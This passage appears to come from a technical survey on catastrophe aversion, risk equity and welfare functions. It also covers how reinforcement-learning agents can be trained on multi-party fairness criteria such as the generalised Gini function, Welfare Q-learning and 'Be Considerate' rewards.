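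A planner could avoid the contradiction by scoring equality separately from the number of deaths. Keeney and Robert Winkler built such a utility model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), with terms for loss of life, equal chances and equal results. But someone still has to decide how much extra variation in the number of deaths to accept for a given amount of equality.

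### When the risks are not independent

Keeney assumed that people's deaths are statistically independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop this assumption. They show that, for two people, an equalising transfer makes the death toll more catastrophic only if the correlation between their deaths afterwards is above a threshold. In the example above, the threshold is about −0.03, so a slight negative correlation would be enough to cancel the effect. Each person could even face a 10% risk with no chance of both dying.

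In larger groups, the least catastrophic arrangement keeps the number of deaths fixed, or lets it vary only between two consecutive whole numbers. If a hundred people each face a 10% risk of death, exactly ten die under this arrangement. An agent that chooses the ten by lot gives everyone the same risk with no variation in the number of deaths, but it also guarantees that ten people die.

Technology can easily make people's risks more equal but also more correlated. Bernard and colleagues mention a better navigation system for cars, which would make up for differences in driving skill and so make people's accident risks more equal. But a software bug could crash the system in every car on the same day. The same goes for any agent that many people rely on at once.

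Checking the correlation between each pair of people isn't enough to tell whether a transfer of risk makes the outcome better or worse. In one of the paper's examples, three people face risks of 75%, 25% and 50%, and a transfer brings all three to 50%. Every pair is uncorrelated both before and after. Yet the chance that all three die falls from 12.5% to zero, while the variance of the number of deaths rises from 0.625 to 0.75. Whether the transfer is an improvement depends on how much worse three deaths are than two.

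### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich review surveys, up to about 2015, that ask people to choose between policies that put lives at risk. Of the 19 results in their summary table, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, 3 point to catastrophe aversion, and 3 are mixed. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants don't want regulators to be catastrophe-averse about risks to life.

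The individual studies are less tidy than this count suggests. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group to die for certain or for everyone to face an independent risk. In the version that Rheinberger and Treich describe, the group had 100 members and the risk was 1/100 each. The gamble has a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing at least two. Of the 118 participants, 100 accepted the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse answer. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 out of 53 preferred the gamble. (If participants assumed that the victim would be picked at random, everyone's risk was 1% under both options, and the question tested their attitude to spread without testing their attitude to equal risks.)

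Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with only enough serum for partial protection. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich class this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses widen the spread in the number of deaths, though only from a standard deviation of 2.96 to 3. Participants surely didn't choose equal doses because of that small difference. When asked separately which option was fairer, they gave answers that matched their choices almost perfectly, so the study is much better evidence that people want equal risks than that they accept catastrophes.

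Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Since the total number of deaths is the same, the answers concern whether deaths occur together, not the risk of a high total. In a follow-up question about how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

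The type of hazard seems to matter too. In Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents, people weighted an accident with $d$ deaths by roughly $d^{0.84}$, which makes ten deaths together about seven times as bad as one. Itaoka and colleagues, in a study of electricity generation, found catastrophe aversion when the hazard was a nuclear accident. A survey of 22 senior French administrators also found catastrophe aversion, although their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers.

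Wording can reverse which option most people choose. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people die for certain, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain option.

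All of these choices were hypothetical. The participants, mostly Americans or Europeans, were playing an unfamiliar role and usually had to ignore costs. Most questions also involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about disasters on the scale of a whole society. In experiments with real money, Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might hit them alone than against one that would hit others too. That fits a preference for sharing bad luck, but shared financial losses are very different from shared deaths.

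### How welfare functions treat a common disaster

The next table scores the three ways deaths could be distributed among the hundred neighbours. A neighbour who lives has an outcome of 1, and one who dies has an outcome of 0. The last column shows how much each risk lowers the expected equally distributed equivalent, using the square-root version from the previous section.

| How the deaths fall | Chance that nobody dies | Average deaths in worst 5% of cases | Fall in equally distributed equivalent |
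|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, drawn at random | 0% | 1 | 1.99% |
| Separate accidents | 36.6% | 3.4 | 1.98% |
| One accident that kills all or none | 99% | 20 | 1% |

A planner who adds up expected outcomes is indifferent among the three. CVaR on the total ranks the common accident as by far the worst, just as it ranked Q above R for Ann and Bob. The equally distributed equivalent ranks the common accident as the mildest, about half as bad as one certain death. This measure penalises inequality between the dead and the living, and there is no such inequality when an accident kills everybody.

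Fleurbaey gets the same ranking for any strictly inequality-averse version of this formula, and defends it. He finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is less acceptable than one that will probably kill nobody. The common accident has the lowest chance of killing anyone for a given number of expected deaths.

Rheinberger and Treich classify the plain sum, sums of concave utilities and criteria based on each person's expected utility as catastrophe-neutral. All of them can be calculated one row at a time, so they rank Q and R equally. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed amount of money per life, is also neutral, as are the main economic models of climate policy.

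A designer can set the attitude to catastrophe separately from inequality aversion by using two functions:

$$\sum_s\pi_s\,g\!\left(\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(u_{is})\right)$$

The notation is the same as in the previous section, and a concave $\varphi$ expresses inequality aversion. The planner is catastrophe-averse if the outer function $g$ is concave and catastrophe-accepting if $g$ is convex. The equally distributed equivalent sets $g$ to the inverse of $\varphi$, which is convex whenever $\varphi$ is concave.

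This flexibility means violating one of Fleurbaey's conditions, because his theorem shows that only the expected equally distributed equivalent satisfies them all. A planner with a concave $g$ and no inequality aversion will sometimes reject a risk that everyone shares equally and wants to take. Defending catastrophe aversion therefore requires a reason for overruling everyone affected.

### Extra weight for very large losses

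The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks very large losses deserve extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich quote his comparison of three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the U.S. population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He worries that governments would put it last.

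Not all of Sunstein's arguments support catastrophe aversion in the strict sense. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two are reasons to calculate expected losses properly and act on them, which a catastrophe-neutral agent would do anyway. Such an agent would also accept his remark, reported in City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios, by Cass R. Sunstein*, that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200, because both amount to 100 expected deaths.

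The claim about 200 million deaths goes further. It probably seems plausible because such a disaster would also harm the survivors, whose courts, hospitals and food supplies might all collapse. A designer can enter those harms in the survivors' rows of the outcome table. Giving extra weight to the number of deaths would then count those harms twice.

Anyone who still wants the extra weight has to choose its size, and the choice makes a large difference. Some European regulators limit how often accidents of each size may happen. If the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. An agent that similarly minimises the expected value of $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of deaths, would accept the certain deaths of up to 200,000 people to remove Sunstein's first problem. That is a thousand times the expected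 loss. With $d^{1.1}$ it would accept up to about 700 deaths. With CVaR over the worst 5% it would accept up to 4,000, because this CVaR is at most 20 times the expected loss.

### Extinction and the people who come later

Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance attracts people only because they worry that a disaster for one generation would threaten the existence of the next. He answers that the population in his model already covers everyone relevant, including future generations.

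Suppose the hundred neighbours are the entire human population and will have 900 descendants if enough of them survive. Suppose also that a life that never happens counts as 0, the same as a death. The common accident, which kills everybody, now carries an expected loss of 10 lives, while the death of one neighbour is still a loss of 1. A planner who simply adds up lives will work ten times as hard to prevent the common accident as to prevent the single death, without any catastrophe aversion. The common accident was half as bad as one certain death under the equally distributed equivalent, but now it is five times as bad even by that measure (1% against 0.2%).

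The answer depends on giving rows to people who may never exist, but Fleurbaey's model assumes a fixed population. A designer who thinks that never being born is no loss to anybody will leave those 900 rows out, and the equally distributed equivalent then again ranks extinction below one certain death. Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence in a climate model that includes the risk of extinction, where low inequality aversion and a preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious climate policy. But according to the Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, valuing large populations tends to raise what a society would pay to avoid a catastrophe but lowers the value of reducing ordinary climate damage, because it raises the discount rate.

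A designer who is worried about extinction and agrees with Sunstein should put a steeper penalty on very large totals. The agent then needs a separate limit on each person's risk, or it may protect the many by putting a few people in much greater danger. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) adds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For an agent, that could mean giving up some reward to avoid irreversible steps.

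A designer who agrees with Fleurbaey should keep the penalty unchanged and add future people to the table, with enough weight that ordinary discounting doesn't make them negligible. If that is impossible, the designer can penalize large death tolls instead, but only those that would leave too few survivors to recover. General catastrophe aversion is a poor substitute for including future people because it applies even to the choice between one death and two, where no future generation is at stake.

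## Training an agent on a vector of outcomes

Training an agent on one of these criteria is simplest when the average return of some single reward ranks policies in the same order as the criterion does, because an ordinary algorithm then works. For most of the criteria no such reward exists, so the designer has to change the algorithm, give the agent a record of what each party has received so far, or both.

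### What a single reward can't express

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which objectives such a reward can express. They require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the objective does, because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

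Their first theorem covers objectives that depend on each party's expected return. A single reward can express one of these only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those returns, a result that Skalse and Abate compare to Harsanyi's theorem. For example, suppose one action gives party 1 a reward of 1, another gives party 2 a reward of 1, and the agent takes the first with probability $p$. An agent that maximises the lowest expected return should choose $p=0.5$. A single reward that pays $w_1$ for the first action and $w_2$ for the second has an average of $pw_1+(1-p)w_2$. This is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at one end or the same everywhere, and no choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$ makes $p=0.5$ the only maximum.

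The second theorem is about risk. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent might hope to adjust the reward at each step so that the new return equals a concave function of the old one, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate show that this is impossible if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, which it nearly always is in practice. If two rewards rank all trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) identically, one return must be a straight-line function of the other. This rules out logarithmic, exponential, power and quadratic utilities. A short proof goes as follows:

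1. Let $x$ be the state-action pair with the highest original reward and $y$ the one with the lowest. Consider only the trajectories made up of $x$ and $y$.
2. Let $N$ be the sum of $\gamma^t$ over the steps at which $x$ occurs. Both the old and the new return are straight-line functions of $N$, so the new return is a straight-line function of the old one.
3. When $\gamma\ge 0.5$, a suitable choice of steps for $x$ can make $N$ any number from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. (With $\gamma=0.5$, this is just writing a number in binary.) These trajectories therefore cover every possible value of the old return.
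4. Any other trajectory has the same old return as one of these, so it must also have the same new return, and it lies on the same line.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that can't happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The designer can then use any transformation, but needs to know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work in other environments.

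In a tree the state already records the past, which suggests adding such a record to the state in other environments. Suppose an agent maximises the average square root of its undiscounted return and must choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. If its return so far is 0, it should take the sure 4, because the average square root is then 2 rather than 1.58. If its return so far is 100, it should gamble, because the average is then 10.24 rather than 10.20. The best action depends on the past, so the agent needs its accumulated return $C$ as part of its state. The designer can then replace each reward $r$ with $f(C+r)-f(C)$, where $f$ is the concave function. With square roots, rewards of 4 and then 5 become 2 and 1, which add up to $\sqrt{9}=3$.

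The same method works for CVaR, with an added search over the threshold $\eta$ in the formula from the first section. When $\eta$ is fixed, the formula becomes the average of a concave function of the return. The agent can learn a policy for each of several thresholds, and the designer keeps the best policy. If the criterion applies CVaR to each party separately, each party needs its own threshold and running total.

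### Training on the welfare of expected returns

The simplest risk-first criterion uses the average as its risk measure and applies a welfare function to the parties' expected returns. Siddique and colleagues trained agents this way in 2020, using the generalised Gini function, which is the full name of the sorted rule from earlier sections. Let $v$ list the parties' expected returns, let $v^{\uparrow}$ be the same list sorted from worst to best, and let the weights $w_1>\dots>w_n>0$ add up to 1. The function is

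$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v)=\sum_i w_i v_i^{\uparrow}=\min_{\sigma}\sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}v_i$$

The second form is the lowest weighted total over all assignments $\sigma$ of the weights to the parties. With expected returns of 4 and 1 and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two assignments give totals of 3 and 2, so the value is 2.

The second form also makes training easy. The weights stay fixed until two parties change places, so the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$, is a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual parties:

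$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{GGF}_w(J)=\sum_i w_{\sigma^*(i)}\nabla_\theta J_i$$

Here $J_i$ is party $i$'s expected return and $\sigma^*$ is the assignment that gives the lowest total. In the example, the worse-off party's gradient gets two thirds of the weight. A change that raises the better-off party's return by 1.5 and lowers the other's by 1 would increase the sum of the returns but reduce the generalised Gini function from 2 to 1.83.

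An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm needs only small changes:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the vector reward.
2. Estimate each party's expected return, sort the parties, and assign the weights.
3. For each action taken, estimate every party's advantage, meaning how much better that party does after this action than it does on average from the same state.
4. Combine the advantages using the weights, then update the policy as if the result were a single advantage.

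This can be unstable when the two returns are almost equal, because a little noise in the second step is enough to change which party counts as worse off and swap the weights.

Siddique and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to remember the past to maximise this criterion, though it may have to act at random. Expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and a random policy without memory can match these frequencies for any policy with memory. In the earlier case with two actions, always choosing the same one gives expected returns of 1 and 0 and a value of 1/3, while tossing a coin to choose gives expected returns of 0.5 each and a value of 0.5. The result also shows that maximising the lowest expected return doesn't require memory, contrary to Skalse and Abate's suggestion that it might, although their theorem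 still holds. The result doesn't extend to a separate CVaR for each party, because CVaR depends on the whole distribution of returns.

The best policy can still depend on where the agent starts. Siddique and colleagues describe a three-state example in which the best plan from the first state includes going up in the second, but an agent that starts in the second state should go down. An agent that recalculates on the way will therefore abandon its own plan, so methods that build a plan backwards from the last step don't work directly. The starting point stops mattering if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead and can get from any recurring state to any other.

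A developer could train a language model in the same way, with groups of users as the parties. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. One style of answer satisfies 80% of the large group and 30% of the small one, and a second satisfies 70% and 60%. Training on the average user favours the first style, by 75% to 69%. The generalised Gini function with the weights above favours the second, by 63% to 47%. However, the small group supplies only a tenth of the data, so its satisfaction rate, which gets the most weight, is also the noisiest estimate. The method also does not help a badly served minority within either group.

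### Training on expected welfare

Maximising expected welfare, meaning the average of the welfare reached in each episode, requires memory. Suppose the agent makes the choice between party 1 and party 2 twice, always from the same state. If it alternates, each party gets 1 and welfare is 1. If it tosses a coin each time, then half the time one party gets 2 and the other gets nothing, and welfare is only 2/3. Expected welfare is then 5/6, which is the most that any policy without memory can achieve. The welfare of expected returns is 1 under both policies.

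*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the difference grows with the number of parties. One of $n$ parties, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one party to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. Welfare is the geometric mean, a rescaled version of the Nash product, so it is 0 if anybody ends up with nothing. An agent that remembers who was lucky leaves that party out and always gets a welfare of 1. An agent without memory guesses right with probability $1/n$, so its expected welfare is $1/n$. But if it guesses uniformly at random, every party's expected return is 1, and so is the welfare of expected returns. With ten parties, this policy has an expected welfare of 0.1, while the welfare of its expected returns is still 1.

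The paper's algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adapts a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect after each action in each state. Each entry becomes a vector with one number per party. To choose an action, the agent adds this vector to what the parties have already received and picks the action with the highest welfare for the total:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}W\big(C+\gamma^{t}Q(s,a')\big)$$

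Here $C$ is the vector of discounted rewards so far, $t$ is the number of steps taken, and $Q(s,a')$ is the table's estimate for action $a'$ in state $s$. The agent must add the vectors before applying $W$, because the welfare of a total is not the sum of the welfares of its parts.

The method is approximate because the agent remembers the past when it acts, but the table estimates future returns as though the agent will ignore the past from then on. The paper also argues that the table always converges, because each update shrinks the difference between any two tables. But an update may not shrink the difference when two actions are nearly tied. If one action leads to (1, 4) and the other to (4, 1), their geometric means are equal, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent's choice and change an entry by 3. The table may well converge in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee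 it.

Some approximation is probably unavoidable. The paper shows that maximising the expected geometric mean is at least as hard as dividing indivisible items among people. Each item becomes a state, and each action gives that item to one person. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division, even with no randomness. By contrast, an efficient algorithm can find the best random policy for the geometric mean of expected returns.

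### Fair on average or in every episode

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defends expected welfare, the harder criterion, with the example of a policy that gives two parties (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The geometric mean of their expected returns is 0.5, but one party gets nothing in every episode, so the geometric mean of what they receive is always 0. Another policy gives each party slightly less than 0.5 every time. This policy has higher expected welfare, even though the random policy scores higher on the welfare of expected returns.

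Siddique and colleagues defend the opposite choice in their August 2026 paper because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two criteria differ, but not which one is fair. This is the same dispute as the one between ex ante and ex post criteria, and the random policy corresponds to Diamond's coin toss. Neither paper's experiments can settle it, because each paper scores agents by its own criterion. The first averages the welfare of individual runs, and the second computes the welfare of average returns.

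The training method in the 2026 paper doesn't match its stated criterion. The agent keeps a running total for each party, and its reward at each step is the increase in the welfare of those totals. As in the square-root example, these increases add up to the welfare of the final returns, so averaging over episodes gives expected welfare. The paper treats this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but for the random policy above, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, expected welfare is 1/3 and the welfare of expected returns is 1/2.

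The method is still useful because it can adjust an agent that somebody else has already trained to maximise total reward. A separate network, QFair, learns to estimate how much each action $a$ will add to welfare, given the state $s$ and the running totals $C$. The agent then reweights its original policy $\pi$:

$$\pi'(a\mid s,C)\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda Q(s,C,a)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on welfare. If the original policy gives one action a 90% chance and another 10%, the second action's $\lambda Q$ must be about 2.2 higher for the two to become equally likely. An action that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much it would help. In practice, Siddique and colleagues also rescale the scores so that their spread is the same in every state. With two actions, a trivial difference in welfare then has as much influence as a disastrous one,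 which is a serious drawback for an agent meant to avoid rare harms.

They tested the original agents, reweighted agents, and agents trained from the start on the generalised Gini function. In one task the agent harvests four crops that grow back at different rates, and in another it collects three resources in a maze of four rooms. The table shows average rewards for agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

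| Task | Agent | Total | Lowest resource | Highest resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvest | Reweighted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvest | Trained on Gini | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| Four rooms | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms | Reweighted | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms | Trained on Gini | 280 | 57 | 146 |

Siddique and colleagues emphasise that reweighting reduced overall inequality without lowering the total. But the worst-off resource still got almost nothing. Training from the start gave that resource far more, but lowered the total by 31% in the harvest task and 3% in the maze. It was also unreliable. With two other standard algorithms, the lowest crop stayed below 0.1 even when the agent trained directly on the Gini function. Reweighting did better in the otter and abalone task, where it kept the smaller population highest.

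The experiments for Welfare Q-learning used two simulated tasks. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each route counts as a party. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords on a grid. Over 50 runs, Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest average geometric mean in both tasks. In the taxi task, an agent trained on the best weighted sum had the highest total but neglected the difficult routes. In the grid task, a similar agent tended to neglect swords. Raising the reward for a sword from 10 to 50 made that agent collect swords and ignore gems, whereas the Welfare Q-learning agent kept roughly the same balance, because multiplying one reward by a constant doesn't change which balance maximizes the product.

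Each episode in these tests lasted 10,000 steps. With that much time, an agent can even out the parties' returns within an episode, so the two criteria will often lead to similar behaviour. The choice between them matters most when episodes are short or one event can outweigh everything else.

### Keeping the memory small

Running totals make the agent's state larger the longer it runs. If each party gets between 0 and 1 at every step and the agent records totals to the nearest 0.1, each party has about 100,000 possible totals after 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old outcomes fade:

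$$C_t=\gamma_p C_{t-1}+u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is what the party receives at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ is a number below 1. The total can never exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most a party can get in one step. With $\gamma_p=0.99$ that limit is 100, so each party has about 1,000 possible totals however long the agent runs. Ten parties still have $10^{30}$ combinations of totals, far too many for a table, so the agent needs a neural network even with this limit.

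Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten parties and two resources to hand out at each step. Two of the parties always benefited a lot from a resource, so an agent that maximised only efficiency would keep choosing them. Agents with complete totals learned to share in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents with fading totals kept learning at every episode length. A $\gamma_p$ of 0.9 was enough when welfare was the Nash product, but maximising the minimum needed 0.99, probably because that reward changes only when the worst-off party's total does.

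Part of the failure may come from feeding the network raw totals that exceed 1,000. For the minimum and the generalised Gini function, only the gaps between the parties' totals affect the best choice, since adding the same amount to everyone's total changes every option's score equally. An agent could record only the gaps, which stay small as long as it treats the parties fairly. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test this.

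Fading also changes what the agent counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh point out that people tend to give less weight to distant events, and describe a case where this seems right. Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob arrives. An agent with a complete memory would favour Bob until he caught up, although nobody wronged him. But with $\gamma_p=0.99$, an outcome loses half its weight every 69 steps, so a loss of 1,000 would count for less than 1 after about 690 steps. That might be acceptable for a missed delivery, but not for a permanent injury. A designer can avoid the problem by recording lasting harms as part of the state, so that they count again at every step.

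### Soft maximin

A soft maximin rule gives the worst-off party most of the influence but, unlike the minimum, still responds to the others. One version, SFELLA, transforms each party's number $x$ as follows and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}$$

Each additional unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. A gain of 10 adds 2.4, but a loss of 3 subtracts 19.

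This makes the choice of scale critical. If one party gains 10 and another loses 3, the total is about −16.7, so the agent does nothing. Dividing both numbers by 10 turns the total into +0.34, and the agent goes ahead. A loss of 1,000 gives a number too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

In small grid-world tests, the parties were objectives such as finishing a task and avoiding side effects. The main alternative was a thresholded ordering, which first brings side effects down to an acceptable level and then considers the task. In a task where the agent delivers bottles that break if dropped, SFELLA made fewer mistakes during training. The thresholded agent sometimes stalled because every action that would finish the task seemed too risky. By the end of training, the two performed equally well in three of four tasks, and SFELLA did badly in the fourth, which involved pushing a box.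 SFELLA was not more robust to changes in reward scale in general. When the reward for avoiding side effects was between 0.01 and 100 times its original size, it did better in 5 of 16 comparisons and worse in 2.

SFELLA's response to gains matters when one objective offers a large benefit. In a task with food, drink and gold, the value of gold rose to 16 times its original level. An agent using SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold and gave up a little food and drink. An agent using an earlier function that flattens gains much more sharply spent 40 steps collecting gold.

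These agents applied $f$ to each objective's expected future return, so a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 get the same score. SFELLA is therefore averse to expected losses but not to risk. To avoid rare disasters, an agent needs to apply $f$ to the actual returns instead and keep a running total of each objective's rewards in its state.

### Testing what the agent has learned

To see how an agent treats the parties, a designer can record every party's return in each test episode, then compute the welfare of the average returns and the average of the episodes' welfare. If the first is much higher, the agent is fair only across episodes. Estimating the first accurately takes many episodes, because random choices are often unbalanced in a small sample. For the policy that picks (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the lowest expected return is 0.5, but estimates of it average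 only 0.31 from 4 episodes and 0.46 from 100. The average of the episodes' lowest returns is 0 for any number of episodes.

A choice on which the two criteria disagree is stronger evidence of which one the agent is following than a gap between the two numbers, which may appear only because the agent had no better option. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the random policy scores 0.5 on the welfare of expected returns and 0.33 on expected welfare. If the agent can also give both parties 0.4 for certain, it should keep the random policy under the first criterion and take the certain option under the second. The designer can also put the agent in the same state with different running totals, such as (10, 2) and (2, 10), and let it give 1 to either party. An agent that has learned expected welfare should give it to whichever party is behind.

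Tail estimates need far more data. If a neighbour has a 1% chance of an accident in each episode, 100 test episodes have a 37% chance of containing no accident. The designer needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the neighbour's average over the worst 5% of cases with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,900 episodes, of which about 99 will contain an accident. If the risk is 0.1%, both tasks need about ten times as many episodes.

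These numbers don't grow in proportion to the number of parties, because each episode produces an outcome for everyone. With 100 neighbours who each face a 1% risk, 757 episodes are enough for a 95% chance of seeing every neighbour's accident at least once. But chance easily misleads an agent that focuses on the worst-off party. In 1,000 episodes with independent accidents, each neighbour has 10 on average, while the unluckiest typically has about 18. The agent would then protect that neighbour as if their risk were nearly twice its true size.

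In a simulator, the designer can make accidents happen more often and give those episodes less weight in the average, which reduces the number of episodes needed. This works only for accidents that the designer has thought to simulate. The designer also has to keep doing this throughout training, because each change in the policy can change who is in danger.

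## Acting for parties whose aims are unknown

To train an agent on a vector reward, the designer must specify the reward each party gets at every step. This is hard when the agent is a robot in a shared kitchen, where nobody knows who will come in next or what they will want to cook. The designer can avoid specifying each party's reward in two ways: by averaging over guesses about what the others want, or by ignoring what they want and measuring how many different things they could achieve.

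### A distribution over possible aims

The first approach comes from *Be Considerate*. In its basic setting the agent works alone and stops in some final state $s'$, and then other parties act from there, following fixed policies. A value function $V$ gives a party's expected return from each state. The agent doesn't know the others' value functions, but it has a list of possible ones, each with a probability $P(V)$. When it finishes, it receives an extra term on top of its usual reward $r_1$:

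$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2F(s')$$

The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count. There are four versions of $F$, where $s_0$ is the starting state:

| Version | $F(s')$ |
|---|---|
| Expected | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | the lowest $V(s')$ among all $V$ with $P(V)>0$ |
| No harm | $\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$ |
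| Worst-off party | $\min_i\,\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_{ij}(s')$ |

In the last row, $V_{ij}$ is the $j$th possible value function of party $i$, and each party has its own coefficient $\alpha_i$ in place of $\alpha_2$.

In the first three versions, the functions on the list can stand for different parties, different guesses about one party, or a mixture. This is convenient, but it fails to distinguish two attitudes that earlier sections treated separately. Taking the minimum over guesses about one party is extreme caution, while taking it over several parties is extreme inequality aversion. The worst-off version separates the two by averaging over the guesses about each party before comparing parties. Suppose Ann's value is −10 or 0 with equal probability and Bob's is −6 for certain. The worst-case version gives −10, the lower of Ann's possible values. With all coefficients set to 1, the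 worst-off version gives −6, Bob's value, because Ann's average is −5.

An example with a doll shows how the first three versions differ. An agent plays with the doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next player, and every step anyone walks carries a penalty of 1. With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=10$, an agent using the expected version leaves the doll close to most of the other players. Under the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for the player furthest away. Under the no-harm version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one player.

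The table below works through a smaller case, with three equally likely next players. It ignores the acting agent's own walking.

| Where the agent leaves the doll | Steps for Ann, Bob and Cat | Expected | Worst case | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Ann and Bob | 1, 1, 6 | −2.67 | −6 | −5.33 |
| In the middle | 3, 3, 4 | −3.33 | −4 | −4.67 |
| Where it was | 5, 5, 2 | −4 | −5 | −4 |

The no-harm version caps each value at its starting level, so the agent gets no credit for saving Ann and Bob four steps each but is penalized for every extra step Cat has to walk. A large enough reward for the agent can still outweigh this penalty. The agent can also cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it. If a single value function covers a whole group, that good can go to a different member from the one harmed.

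*Be Considerate* suggests the worst-case version may help avoid rare disasters. This works when the disaster results from a party having an unlikely aim, but not when it results from an unlikely accident, because a value function already averages over accidents. The neighbour's 1% chance of losing 1,000, for example, would count as −10 in every version.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the distinction matters, in which a robot cooking in a university dormitory should leave some milk for others and avoid contaminating food for students with severe allergies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next student has an allergy, and that contamination would then reduce the value for that student by 1,000. The expected version counts this as −10, while the worst-case version counts it as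 −1,000, and would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. Neither paper tries the compromise of applying CVaR to the distribution over value functions, which would give −200 over the worst 5%.

The 2024 paper presents the method as a form of pluralistic alignment, which means fitting an AI system to people's diverse values. It reports no new experiments, but suggests replacing the minimum with the generalised Gini function from the previous section, or having each group vote on a single value function.

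### How much to care

The main experiments in *Be Considerate* take place in Craft World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer and then make a box in a locked factory. There is only one key. In one experiment, two agents act at the same time, so the first receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the second's reward at every step instead of a term at the end. The second agent follows a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1=1$, the first agent learns one of three behaviours.

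| $\alpha_2$ | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

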